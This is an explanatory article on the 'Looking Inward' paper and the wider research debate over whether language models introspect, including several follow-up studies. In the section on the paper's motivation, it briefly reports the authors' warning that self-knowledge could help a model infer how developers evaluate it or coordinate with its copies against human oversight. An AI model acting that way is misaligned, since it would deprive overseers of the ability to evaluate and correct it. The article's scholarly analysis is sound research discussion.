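# The reception of Felix Binder's "Looking Inward" and the debate over language model introspection

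## What the paper tested and claimed

People introspect when they learn about their own thoughts and feelings by attending to them rather than by watching their own behavior. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also make statements about themselves. But they learn to write from human text, so a model that says it enjoys a topic may only be echoing that text. In October 2024, Binder, Chua and seven colleagues proposed a test in *Looking Inward* of whether a model can know anything about itself beyond what anyone could learn from its training data. They reported that some models pass, at least on simple tasks.

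Felix Binder and James Chua share first authorship of "Looking Inward." Binder has a background in cognitive science and now works on alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to his profile at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. The other authors include Owain Evans of the research group Truthful AI, Ethan Perez of the AI company Anthropic, and Robert Long of Eleos AI, which studies the welfare of AI systems.

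A language model takes in a text and computes the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Each such computation is called a forward pass, and the model cannot write out intermediate steps within it. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, which changes how it responds. Philosophers use "privileged access" to mean a way of knowing about oneself that an outside observer with the same evidence does not have. Binder, Chua and colleagues give an example on their conference poster, in which Bob can observe everything Alice does, but only Alice knows that she is thinking about polar bears.

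### The definition

The authors define introspection as access to facts about oneself that nobody could derive, by logic or by induction, from the training data alone. To make this testable they use two clauses. A model M1 knows a fact F by introspection if:

1. M1 correctly reports F when asked, and
2. a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not report F.

The definition rules out certain sources for the fact but does not specify how M1 gets at it. "The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6" does not count as introspective because many models can work it out. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" probably does not count either, since the training data or the prompt is likely to contain it. *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, the paper's online summary, adds a borderline case, "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication". If M1's training included many corrections of its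 sums, another model could draw the same conclusion from them. Otherwise, the fact could be introspective.

The experiments tested only a weaker version of the second clause. The researchers could not give M2 all of a commercial model's training data, so they gave it examples of M1's behavior and assumed that these would work roughly as well. They also concede in a footnote that M2's failure does not prove that a fact cannot be derived from the training data. The October 2024 abstract used the phrase "originates from internal states" to describe the knowledge in question. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) dropped that phrase from the abstract of the version of *Looking Inward* published at ICLR, a machine learning conference. In that version they restrict the word "introspection" to privileged access to one's own behavior, though critics still dispute the use of the word.

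"Looking Inward" tested predictions about behavior, even though the interest is in inner states. Binder explained to readers online that researchers cannot yet look inside a model well enough to check whether its statement about an inner state is true. Anyone can check a prediction about behavior by running the model.

### The experiment

Suppose the researchers ask a model whether a company should charge customers for software updates. Option A is "Let's do it!" and option B is "This is unnecessary". This question is the object-level prompt, and the model's choice, A, is the ground truth. In a separate conversation, with no record of the first, they quote the same question and ask whether the model would have chosen the more wealth-seeking option. The correct answer is "Yes", even if "No" might better fit the model's public image.

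The hypothetical question always concerns a property of the answer, not the answer itself, because a model could otherwise succeed by ignoring the words "suppose you were asked" and answering the quoted question. Binder noted that GPT-3.5 can reproduce its own answers fairly well but has trouble extracting a property of them. The properties include the first, second or third character or word of the response, whether it starts with a vowel, whether a number is even, whether a multiple-choice answer falls among certain options, and whether a choice matches an ethical stance such as wealth-seeking.

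The researchers also barred written reasoning. For example, a model might be given the sequence fish, dog, panda and asked for the second character of the animal it would name next. If written reasoning were allowed, it could write "Lion" and read off the "i". Instead, it has to predict the animal and find the character within the forward pass.

Six sets of tasks supplied the material for fine-tuning:

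- sentences from Wikipedia to complete
- sequences of countries to continue
- sequences of colors to continue
- dilemmas about wealth
- dilemmas about power
- ARC, a collection of science questions

Another six served only for testing:

- sentences from stories
- sequences of animals
- sequences of English words
- dilemmas about short-term gain
- dilemmas about self-preservation
- MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects

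Training and testing used the same properties. For example, a model that had learned to predict the second character of its Wikipedia completions then had to predict the second character of an animal's name. The test therefore measures transfer to new content, and gives little evidence about transfer to new kinds of question.

"Looking Inward" bases its main argument on a comparison between self-prediction and cross-prediction. The researchers fine-tuned a model on about 30,000 hypothetical questions, with answers taken from its own behavior, to produce M1, which then answered new questions about itself (self-prediction). They fine-tuned a different model, M2, on the same questions about M1 and had it predict M1's behavior (cross-prediction). Because the first round of fine-tuning slightly shifts a model's behavior, they took M2's examples from M1 after that shift, so M2 was trained on the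 same behavior it would be graded on. If M1 relied only on its training examples, M2 should predict M1's behavior about as well as M1 does.

"Looking Inward" tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o and Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 (Llama 70B below), all in use in 2024. Its numbers describe these models, not the much stronger ones in use in December 2026.

### The results

Binder and colleagues report these accuracies on the six test sets:

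| Model whose behavior is the target | Self-prediction before fine-tuning | Self-prediction after fine-tuning | Cross-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 26.4% | 48.5% | 31.8% (by GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 49.4% | 36.6% (by Llama 70B) |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.3% | 37.3% | 0.8 points below self-prediction |

The main result is in the first row. Llama 70B predicted its own behavior 17 points better than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o was the more capable model in general. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama 70B did, by about 13 points, so a difference in ability between the two models cannot explain both results. GPT-3.5 showed almost no advantage in predicting itself.

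Models without fine-tuning refused about half of the hypothetical questions, and the researchers scored each refusal as an error. Part of the improvement after fine-tuning therefore comes from models simply learning to answer. This does not affect the gap between self-prediction and cross-prediction, because both models had been fine-tuned and rarely refused.

"Looking Inward" compares the 49% average with a baseline that always guesses the most common answer for that model, task and property. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, always guessing "even" scores 80%. Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as this baseline, with only GPT-4o slightly ahead. Afterwards, GPT-4o beat it on some properties but still failed on others, such as the third word of its response. Accuracy also varied widely between properties. GPT-4o rose from 19.0% to 49.8%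 on the second character, but only from 78.0% to 86.8% on ethical stance, the property that sounds most like self-knowledge. Binder pointed out that perfect prediction is impossible because OpenAI's models do not always give the same response to the same prompt, even with randomness turned off.

To check whether M2 simply needed more examples, the researchers varied the number from 1,000 to 30,000. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama 70B stopped improving at around 10,000 examples, at 35.2%. That is about 13 points below Llama 70B's accuracy at predicting itself, a smaller gap than the headline result but still a large one. A reader also raised the concern that the questions addressed M2 as "you" while asking about another model. Binder replied that the team had not tested whether this mattered, but the conference version includes the test. When the questions referred to "another model",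 GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting GPT-4 rose from 34.9% to 35.7%, compared with 48.6% for GPT-4 predicting itself.

A second line of evidence concerns calibration, the match between the probabilities in a model's predictions and the frequencies in its behavior. If a model asked for an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, then a perfectly calibrated model asked for the second character of its answer would say "a" 70% of the time. The researchers sampled each prompt 20 times and measured the average deviation between prediction and behavior. When Llama 70B predicted its own animal names, the deviation was 23.0 points before fine-tuning and 8.7 after self-prediction training, compared with 21.3 for GPT-4o trained to predict Llama. Llama's improvement is striking because the fine-tuning examples contained only the model's top answer and no information about the runners-up.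 GPT-4o was better calibrated about itself than the model trained to predict it was, on all four properties tested. But Llama 70B was worse calibrated about itself on ethical stance, with a deviation of 25.3 points compared with 19.5 for the model trained to predict it.

In the last main experiment, the researchers changed a model's behavior to see whether its predictions about itself would change too. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it again on 1,000 responses from another company's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The examples were ordinary prompts and answers, with no hypothetical questions. GPT-4o's behavior shifted, including on prompts outside the new examples. On prompts where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7%. If the model had been relying on a memorized description of itself,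 its predictions would have matched the old behavior more often than the new.

The effect is clearest on yes-or-no properties, where random guessing would score 50%. For ethical stance, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behavior in 76.0% of cases. GPT-4 gave similar results. Llama 70B's results were weaker, and its predictions of whether its answer would fall among certain options matched its old behavior 69.6% of the time. With more than about 1,000 new examples, models began to lose the ability to predict their own behavior at all.

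### Self-simulation and its limits

Binder and colleagues suggest a mechanism they call self-simulation. When asked for the second character of its completion of "Near the summits of Mount", a model would first compute internally what it would write, "Fuji", using the same machinery that normally produces the answer. An extra step in later layers of the network would then compute the property, "u". The calibration results led the researchers to think that the model simulates a distribution of possible answers, not just the most likely one.

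"Looking Inward" offers self-simulation as speculation and does not test it by examining the models' internals. GPT-4o predicted the first word of its response 61.6% of the time, the second word 15.1% and the third 8.6%. This decline fits self-simulation, because each further word would require simulating more text in a single forward pass. But later words are harder for any predictor, so accuracy could also decline without self-simulation.

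The models could not reliably predict features of their longer responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, the length of an answer, or whether a film review would be positive. They also could not predict whether the question "Are you sure?" would make them change their answers. Most failed to beat the guesser on these questions. Binder and his colleagues left the questions out of the main comparison, reasoning that a property no model can predict cannot reveal an advantage.

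Training in self-prediction did not generalize to other kinds of self-knowledge either. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what a model knows about itself and its circumstances, GPT-4o scored 0.47 before the training and 0.48 after. The one clear gain, from 0.26 to 0.41, came on predicting its own tokens, which is nearly the task it had practiced. Tests of whether copies of a model could coordinate showed no real improvement. "Looking Inward" acknowledges that the tasks on which models succeeded have no practical use, since one can find out what a model would do with a prompt by running it.

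### Why the authors thought it mattered

"Looking Inward" suggests that introspection could make models more honest, meaning that they would accurately report their beliefs and how confident they are in them. Even someone with a large model's full training data would struggle to work out everything it knows, so a model with some access to its own knowledge could tell users when to trust it. Binder and his colleagues had greater hopes for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models. Researchers now reconstruct a model's concepts and goals from outside, but a model that could report them might reveal a dangerous goal before deployment. The paper also warns that the same access could help a model work out how its developers evaluate it, or coordinate with its copies against human oversight.

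The boldest hope concerned moral status, or whether a model's interests count for their own sake. In 2023, Perez and Long had proposed investigating this partly through models' own reports about suffering or preferences. Such reports are currently poor evidence, because training on human talk about feelings would produce them whether or not they were true. A model with privileged access to itself could base its reports on something other than that training data. A reader objected that predicting one's outward behavior is very different from reporting one's inner processes, which Binder called "a fair point". Binder wrote that the result did not show that models' self-reports are true, but that it made research on them more promising than if the models had shown no special access to themselves.

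## The objection that the models were only being consistent

Early discussion of "Looking Inward" took place on forums and in newsletters. On October 18, 2024, the authors posted their summary, *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss new work. The main critics there doubted that a model needs to know anything about itself to produce the measured results, which they did not dispute.

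### A question with extra words in front

A commenter called Archimedes found it obvious that a model would predict its own outputs better than another model would, and offered an analogy from statistics. If someone splits a dataset into two random halves and fits a linear and a logistic regression to each half, the two linear regressions may well resemble each other more than either resembles a logistic one, but nobody would conclude from this that linear regression is introspective.

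Another commenter, Thane, gave a more specific account of what fine-tuning might do. Before fine-tuning, a model that reads "if you were asked this question, what would be the third letter of your response?" may try to engage with the hypothetical and confuse itself. Fine-tuning rewards correct answers, and the easiest way to produce them is to ignore the opening words, answer the question, and take the third letter of the answer. The model would then beat other models at predicting its own answers, because the test would measure only whether it gives the same answer when the wording changes slightly.

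One of the paper's authors replied with an example. A model has to name the next country in the list Laos, Peru, Fiji. Suppose it says "Honduras". If the hypothetical question asks for the third letter of its response, the correct answer is "n". (The author wrote "o", the second letter, and Archimedes pointed out the mistake.) The model therefore cannot succeed by ignoring the hypothetical and giving its usual answer, "Honduras".

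Thane agreed that the outputs differ, but did not think the hypothetical had anything to do with it. The model could be treating the first of these questions as if it were the second:

- If you were asked for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji, what would be the third letter of your response?
- What is the third letter of the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji?

Either way, the model has to find "Honduras" and extract a letter within one forward pass. Models can do similar things with facts about the world, such as naming the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton".

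The author accepted that the words "if you were asked" might not matter, but pointed out that a second model the researchers trained on the first one's behavior still could not predict which country the first would name. By contrast, any capable model can work out who Clinton's mother was, because its training data contains the necessary facts.

By this stage both sides were describing almost the same mechanism. Self-simulation, which Binder and colleagues had proposed, also consists of computing an answer and then a property of that answer. They write that introspection "can be viewed as a form of self-consistency" between a report and what it reports. The two sides still disagreed about whether this mechanism gives a model knowledge of itself. By the paper's definition it does, since M1 gets the fact right and M2 does not. On Thane's reading, M1 is answering a question about countries,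 and its answer also happens to be true of M1.

### How well the replies work

Owain Evans replied to Archimedes that models predict themselves poorly without fine-tuning. Without it, GPT-3.5 was worse at predicting itself than Llama 70B was at predicting it, and GPT-4 was only slightly better at predicting itself than other models were. This answers Archimedes well because it shows that the advantage is not automatic, but it does not answer Thane, who proposed that fine-tuning teaches the shortcut.

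"Looking Inward" also points out that more examples eventually stop helping M2. But this should happen on Thane's account too, because if M1 answers each question afresh, it draws on everything that shapes its answers, while M2 has only the patterns it picked up from the examples. The experiment in which GPT-4o's predictions followed its changed behavior has the same weakness as a reply, since a model that answers the quoted question afresh will change its predictions whenever its answers change.

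Calibration is a harder case for this objection. Archimedes had suggested asking a model for its three most likely answers, or for the probability of each. One of the authors pointed to the calibration results, which extended to the models' second and third choices. Archimedes found this somewhat persuasive, but offered another analogy, a black box that produces random whole numbers. Anyone can find out how often the numbers end in 7 by running the box many times and looking at the last digits, without knowing how it works. A model might likewise produce a new answer for each hypothetical question and take a letter from it.

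The analogy is inexact because a model's randomness enters only after the forward pass, when software picks a token from the probabilities the network has computed. To predict how often the second letter will be "a", the network has to combine the chances of "cat", "bat" and any similar answers in one pass, which is more than taking a letter from a single answer. But it would have to do the same if someone asked it directly for the second letter of the next animal, so calibration does not show which question the model is answering.

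The researchers tested two other explanations that do not involve introspection. M1 might follow a simple rule, such as repeating the last item in a sequence, but they argue that a more capable M2 would have learned such a rule as well. Training in self-prediction might also make M1's behavior more predictable. To check this, they selected prompts on which the trained and untrained models' answers were about equally varied, and the results held. Neither argument addresses Thane's account. Archimedes suggested a more relevant test, comparing the model's internal activations on the plain question with those on the hypothetical one, but the researchers did not run it.

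Binder argued that a model could learn something about itself even through Thane's mechanism. People learn about their values from thought experiments such as the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. Someone who imagines diverting it may discover that they care more about consequences than they had thought. Similarly, a model that predicts it would recommend subscription fees could learn that it tends to favor wealth, though it would learn nothing about itself from predicting that it would name Paris as the capital of France.

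Binder's argument shows how self-simulation could lead to self-knowledge, but the experiment does not show that the models went on to infer anything about their own values. To answer the wealth question correctly, a model only has to judge whether the option it would choose is the more wealth-seeking one.

Thane also proposed a more convincing test. A model that knows it dislikes violent films should be able to predict, without composing the review, that its review of a slasher film would be negative. Evans doubted that knowing such patterns would need privileged access, since an outside observer might learn them too. Film reviews were among the longer responses that most models failed to predict. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that the models could not simulate enough text in one forward pass, but the failure also means that the models had no general picture of their own tastes to use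 instead.

### Other objections in the discussion

One reader objected to the definition, which requires facts that nobody could derive from the training data. In a sense, training data determines the whole model, including every fact about its outputs, so the definition taken literally seemed impossible to meet. A co-author replied that training also involves chance, including the random numbers that a network starts from, but conceded that someone with those numbers and enormous computing power could reproduce the model exactly. The definition therefore makes sense only as a claim about what is practical to derive. *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* referred to knowledge not "inferable" from training data. The introduction to the later conference version moved closer to the practical reading by changing this to "easily inferred", but the formal definition did not change.

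Another reader thought the accuracy was suspiciously low, because a model with access to itself could run the question internally and get nearly everything right. Binder replied that the model must also extract a property of the result in the same forward pass. Low accuracy does not favor Thane's account either, since a model that ignored the hypothetical would face the same two steps.

The same reader argued that a model with real access to itself would not need fine-tuning to use it. Binder thought the training drew out an ability the models already had. Self-prediction is an unusual task, and in earlier, unreported runs the models stopped improving after a certain point, as one would expect if they were learning to use an existing ability. The reader doubted that a plateau shows this. Binder also noted that if fine-tuning merely taught models to do well on the test, it should have helped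 M2 as much as M1.

A further objection was that the test covers the wrong cases, because researchers cannot check the reports that matter, such as those of suffering or of a hidden goal. Letting a model run itself would make the paper's tasks trivial but would not help with questions about its welfare. One reply was that interpretability has a similar problem, since researchers often judge explanations of a network by how plausible they seem. One of the paper's authors added that many self-knowledge questions have checkable answers, such as whether a model would solve a given math problem. Training a model on a large and varied set of these might make its answers to the uncheckable ones more reliable. But this depends on the ability carrying over from one kind of question to another, and "Looking Inward" found almost no sign of that in the models it tested.

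### Calling the function

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter about AI, reached a similar view in *AI #87* in October 2024. Mowshowitz wrote that the obvious way to find the value of a function f(x) is to call the function and look at the output. A model can do this with itself, and no other model can do it with that model, so in theory it should predict its own behavior perfectly, apart from randomness. Mowshowitz thought that the result was worth confirming, but that such an ability would have no moral implications and would not show that a model is conscious.

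Mowshowitz also doubted that the comparison was fair, because Llama 70B uses its whole network to produce its own behavior, and GPT-4o would hardly devote as much of its capacity to imitating Llama after modest fine-tuning. M2's plateau only partly answers this, since it shows that going from 10,000 to 30,000 examples made little difference, but not what would happen with far more data.

The authors later described their result more narrowly. Their October 2024 abstract called it "evidence for introspection", while the ICLR 2025 abstract calls it "evidence for privileged access". The new abstract also omits the suggestion that models might report feelings or desires, which the conference version discusses in an appendix. The title and list of contributions still refer to introspection.

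The narrower claim, that M1 has privileged access, is easier to defend against Thane and Mowshowitz. It requires only that M1 can reach the answer in a way that M2 cannot, and M1 can do so simply because it produces the answer. The cross-prediction experiment is good evidence for this, but much weaker evidence that M1 represents the answer as a fact about itself.

A later LessWrong essay, *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, illustrates this distinction with an example. Suppose someone asks, "If you were asked whether Lincoln was the 14th president, would you answer yes or no?" Anyone who knows that Lincoln was not the 14th president can answer without examining their own beliefs. The essay suggests that models often succeed in the same way, with one piece of stored information producing both the behavior and the prediction, so that the two match without the model observing itself. The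 network may have computed that the claim is false before it reaches the part of the prompt that asks for a prediction.

The essay also gives general reasons to doubt that models introspect. They learn mainly by predicting text that others wrote, and knowing how they themselves work would help little with that. To continue a Reddit thread in which someone describes their mental imagery, for example, a model needs to know about people, not about itself. It also has no particular reason to treat the word "I" as referring to itself. These points apply mostly to models without special training, and the author accepts that developers could probably train a model to introspect, citing "Looking Inward" in support. But the essay concludes that no existing experiment clearly demonstrates introspection in any model.

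### Self-prediction without special training

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested whether models can predict themselves without any fine-tuning for the task. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks, and the models may not reason in writing before they make a prediction:

- **Word prediction (200 items).** The model predicts a particular word of the answer it would give to a question.
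- **Ethical dilemmas (196 items).** It predicts which of two actions it would favor after reasoning step by step.
- **Prompt reconstruction (200 items).** It sees one of its own answers and picks which of several similar questions produced it.
- **Heads Up (200 items).** It writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model has to guess the word.

Models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would arise about 2% of the time (p = 0.021). This partly answers the complaint that self-prediction appears only after training.

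But Naphade and colleagues dropped the control that made the comparison in "Looking Inward" informative. In that paper, M2 was trained on thousands of examples of M1's behavior. In the later study, the other models had no such examples, so their failure does not show that M1 knows anything an informed observer could not. Even without self-knowledge, a model that answers consistently would outperform one that had seen no examples of its behavior.

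The individual scores are also hard to interpret. Nearly every model scored above 90% on Heads Up, so the task barely distinguishes between them. For prompt reconstruction, the main text describes a choice among five questions, but the sample prompt in the appendix offers three. The lowest scores, around 36%, would be well above chance with five options but barely above it with three. The table of scores also has a row labeled "Self Introspection" that the paper does not explain.

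Another experiment suggests how consistency could arise. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, to respond to 500 questions with arbitrary words from a list of 50. They then asked it what its first or second word would be, a kind of question absent from its training examples. The model became better at predicting the words it had learned to give, though the researchers had made the task easier by restricting its output to the 50 words. They conclude that it had come to use its answer to a prompt as its answer to questions about that prompt too. They present this as an explanation of introspection, but it is very close to the shortcut that Thane described.

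The ethical dilemmas provide a better test of Thane's account, because the model's immediate answer may differ from the one it would reach after reasoning. The researchers generated 750 dilemmas and kept the 196 on which three other models disagreed most. They then collected three sets of probabilities for the two actions:

1. the model's conclusion after written reasoning, averaged over ten runs
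2. its immediate answer
3. its immediate prediction of what it would conclude after reasoning

If a model ignored the hypothetical and just answered the dilemma, its prediction would match its immediate answer. But the prediction from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was much closer to its reasoned conclusion than its immediate answer was, so it was not simply ignoring the hypothetical.

The model may still not have been using knowledge of itself. The researchers studied how asking for a prediction changes attention, the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier parts of a text, in another model, Qwen3-32B. When they asked for a prediction, the model spread its attention more widely over the prompt. Copying this attention pattern into the run that produced an immediate answer accounted for 23.9% of the difference between the two runs. The researchers suggest that wider attention leads to a broader and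 more careful analysis of the dilemma, much as written reasoning would. If so, asking for a prediction may bring the model's answer closer to the reasoned one just by making it analyze the dilemma more carefully. Comparing the predictions with answers to a prompt that asks for careful thought, but does not mention the model's future conclusion, would help to distinguish this effect from self-knowledge.

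## Models that describe learned behaviors, and the demand for privileged access

The questions in "Looking Inward" each concern a model's answer to a single prompt. People also know more general things about themselves, such as that they are careful with money. In January 2025, Jan Betley, James Chua, Owain Evans and three colleagues asked in "Tell me about yourself" whether models can describe such tendencies. Chua and Evans had also worked on "Looking Inward".

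The researchers fine-tuned models on examples of a behavior without describing the behavior. They trained some models on decisions that favored risk, others on code with security flaws, and a third group on Make Me Say, a game in which one player tries to get the other to say a secret word. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) later reused these three settings with Gemma and Qwen models.

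After the training, the researchers asked the models about themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in the risk setting, the model answered "Risk-seeking" when asked "How would you describe your predisposition when deciding between two lotteries?" *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that a model trained on the flawed code could state "The code I write is insecure". Nobody had trained the models to make such statements.

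### Could an observer have learned the same thing?

This is probably not introspection by the definition in "Looking Inward". The training data includes the risky decisions, and almost any capable model that read them would call whoever made them risk-seeking.

Evans's doubt about film tastes, raised three months earlier in the discussion of *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, applies here too. It rested on a distinction between introspection as noticing a current mental state, such as a headache coming on, and introspection as recognizing a pattern in one's behavior, such as shyness among new people. Outsiders can often learn such patterns too, so Evans was more interested in current states, or in patterns that an outsider could learn only from a large, varied dataset that would be hard to build.

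*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by contrast, holds that models need privileged access to their own internals to give these answers. This is a reasonable view, because the model does not have the training examples in front of it when it answers, so it must be drawing on whatever the training changed inside the network. But a model also draws on its internals when it names the capital of France, and nobody calls that introspection. The risk result is different because the model connected one of its own dispositions to a word that was not in the examples.

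A follow-up by Plunkett and colleagues, which the same paper describes, makes this harder to explain as guesswork. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions according to randomly generated weights. A model choosing an apartment, for example, might learn to weigh rent three times as heavily as floor space. The models could report their weights accurately without observing their own choices, and training improved these reports. Because the weights were random, a model could not have inferred them from people's usual preferences. But an outsider with a record of the choices could still estimate the weights with ordinary statistics, so Evans's doubt applies here as well.

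To study the mechanism, Wang and colleagues had a model learn the risk-seeking behavior only through a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers added to the network's activations. The model could still describe its tendency, although *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* says that this kind of self-knowledge survives only sometimes. Both papers suggest a possible link to concept injection, a test of whether models notice an artificially added concept. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, calls a year of results on concept injection "fairly messy".

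On a simpler reading, a vector that pushes the network toward risk could make both the risky option and the phrase "risk-seeking" more likely, without the model drawing on any information about itself. The same worry arose in the Lincoln example, where one piece of stored information produced both the behavior and the report. If the vector merely makes the idea of risk more prominent, the model should also tend to describe other people as risk-seeking.

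### What current models get wrong about themselves

Betley and colleagues trained each model on one behavior, whereas ordinary training covers a very wide range of tasks and seems to leave models with a poor picture of themselves. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were. In a normal chat, the developer's hidden instructions include the model's name, so Variengien left those instructions out and let the models assign probabilities to several guesses. The models identified the right family, such as Claude, but not their version or their tier (Haiku or Opus, for example).

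The models also misjudged their abilities. Variengien asked them to estimate their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Recent models guessed too low, and Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates. Variengien then let models search the web and write code to test themselves, but their estimates barely changed. When an estimate did change, it was mostly because the model had found its training cutoff date and assumed it must be a model released after that. Variengien calls these "quick experimental results" and suggests that models' beliefs about themselves come more from text about earlier models than from their own behavior.

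*Know Thyself?* (2025), an earlier study, supports the same conclusion. It tested whether models could recognize text they had written. They could not do so reliably, and they mostly attributed text to GPT and Claude. Their written reasoning often associated these families with advanced models and high-quality text, which suggests they were judging by reputation.

The failures on version names do not count against "Looking Inward", since Binder and colleagues never expected a model to know its name by introspection. The results on ability are more relevant to the paper's claim, because "Looking Inward" left open whether a model could know by introspection that it is bad at multiplication. But to estimate its score on an index, a model also has to know how other models score, including ones released after its training data ended. It could have a good sense of which problems it can solve and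 still have no idea how it compares with other models.

Some evidence suggests that models have this more local kind of knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were well calibrated when they judged their own answers, and that several models could learn to predict whether they knew the answer to a question. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) tests whether models can use knowledge of their internal states strategically, an approach borrowed from animal research that doesn't rely on self-reports. Leading models released since early 2024 showed increasing signs that they could use their confidence in an answer and anticipate what they would say. A model may therefore be able to tell that it is about to get a question wrong but still be unable to say how good it is in general.

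### When the other model is almost the same

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, March 2025) raised a different problem. If M1 predicts its own behavior better than M2 does, M2 may do worse simply because it is a different sort of model, with different training data and built-in tendencies. Every model is more similar to itself than to any other, so it should have some advantage in predicting itself even without introspection. M1's advantage is therefore more convincing as evidence of introspection the more closely M2 resembles M1.

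To test this, they needed a fact about each model that they could measure directly, and they used the probabilities that a model assigns to sentences. Take the pair "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". The direct measure of a model's preference is the difference between the two log probabilities:

ΔDirect = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

For the second measure, ΔMeta, the researchers asked the model about the sentences, for example which was better English. They compared the probabilities of the possible replies, "1" and "2". When the prompt showed both sentences, they averaged over the two orders. If models can introspect on their knowledge of grammar, model A's ΔMeta should match its own ΔDirect better than it matches the ΔDirect of a very similar model B.

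The experiment covered 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, and eight ways of wording the question. From 1,048 sentence pairs, the researchers kept the 294 on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. They ranked pairs of models by similarity:

1. a model paired with itself
2. two versions of a model that started training from different random numbers
3. a base model and its instruction-tuned version
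4. other models from the same family
5. unrelated models

They also measured similarity by how closely two models' ΔDirect scores correlated.

All the models judged grammar better than chance by both methods, so they had understood the question. But a model's replies agreed only weakly with its own probabilities, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The replies matched the model's own probabilities significantly better than those of unrelated models, but not significantly better than those of its close relatives. In a second experiment, Song and colleagues asked models which of two words better continued a text, and again found no evidence of privileged access.

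Their control for similarity is very strict, and perhaps too strict. Imagine that A's replies really are a noisy readout of A's own probabilities, with errors that have nothing to do with B. The correlations (r) would then follow this rule:

r(Meta A, Direct B) = r(Meta A, Direct A) × r(Direct A, Direct B)

The match between A's replies and B's probabilities would rise in proportion to the similarity of the two models. A has a similarity of 1 to itself and would fall on the same line as the other models. A regression testing for an advantage beyond similarity could therefore find none, even though A was reading its own probabilities. The low kappa is the better reason to doubt that these models have much access to their own grammatical preferences, because it does not have this problem.

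The critique still matters for "Looking Inward", which mainly compared Llama 70B with GPT-4o, a model from a different company. Binder and colleagues reduced the difference by training M2 on thousands of M1's answers, but this did not make GPT-4o a near copy of Llama. A more demanding test would use as M2 another Llama, trained from different random starting weights and then on M1's answers. If it predicted M1 as well as M1 did, M1's access would be privileged only in the sense that dissimilar models lack it. M1 could still have self-knowledge, just as identical twins who can guess each other's lunch orders by asking themselves what they would like still know their own preferences.

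The negative result also contradicts "Looking Inward" less than the two titles suggest. Song, Mahowald and Hu used no fine-tuning, because they wanted to know whether models introspect without being trained to. In "Looking Inward", models without fine-tuning did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Both studies therefore found little evidence of introspection in models without fine-tuning, and only "Looking Inward" went on to fine-tune them. Naphade and colleagues later reported a self-prediction advantage without special training, but they did not match their models for similarity.

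### The temperature dispute

In June 2025, Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan proposed a more permissive definition of introspection. On their "lightweight" account, a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism, and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the description. This holds even if an outsider could describe it just as well.

Comsa and Shanahan used the example of sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token from the probabilities the network has computed. At a low temperature the text is predictable, and raising the temperature makes it more varied and eventually strange. They asked Gemini models to write a short sentence about elephants and then say whether their temperature was high or low. According to Zakharova's *Missing the Subject*, the model could recognize a low temperature from its sentence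 but needed to write more text before it could recognize a high one, and its accuracy varied. Comsa and Shanahan counted the correct reports as introspection because the temperature had influenced them through the text.

In August 2025, Song, Lederman and colleagues replied in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* with the example of someone who takes a sleeping person's temperature, then wakes them and shows them the thermometer. The person reads it and correctly says that they have a fever. Their temperature caused the reading and the reading caused the report, so the lightweight definition is satisfied. But the person has not introspected, because anyone in the room could have read the thermometer.

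They propose that a process counts as introspection only if it gives information about internal states more reliably than any process that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The third party must have no special knowledge of the situation. They argue on practical grounds that self-reports are worth having if they save researchers the trouble of examining a model from outside, which a report doesn't do if an outsider could produce it with no more computation.

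They then tested the elephant example on four models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Gemini models in the original study were no longer available. They asked each model for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft). They ran each prompt three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. Whatever the real temperature, the models nearly always reported a high one after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence. Three of the four also reported a high temperature more often when the sentence was about a fictional creature.

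In a second study, they kept only the sentences written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5, and asked all four models to judge the temperature of each. The models did no better than chance whether they had just written the sentence, were later shown it as someone else's text, or were judging another model's sentence, so they had no advantage in judging their own writing.

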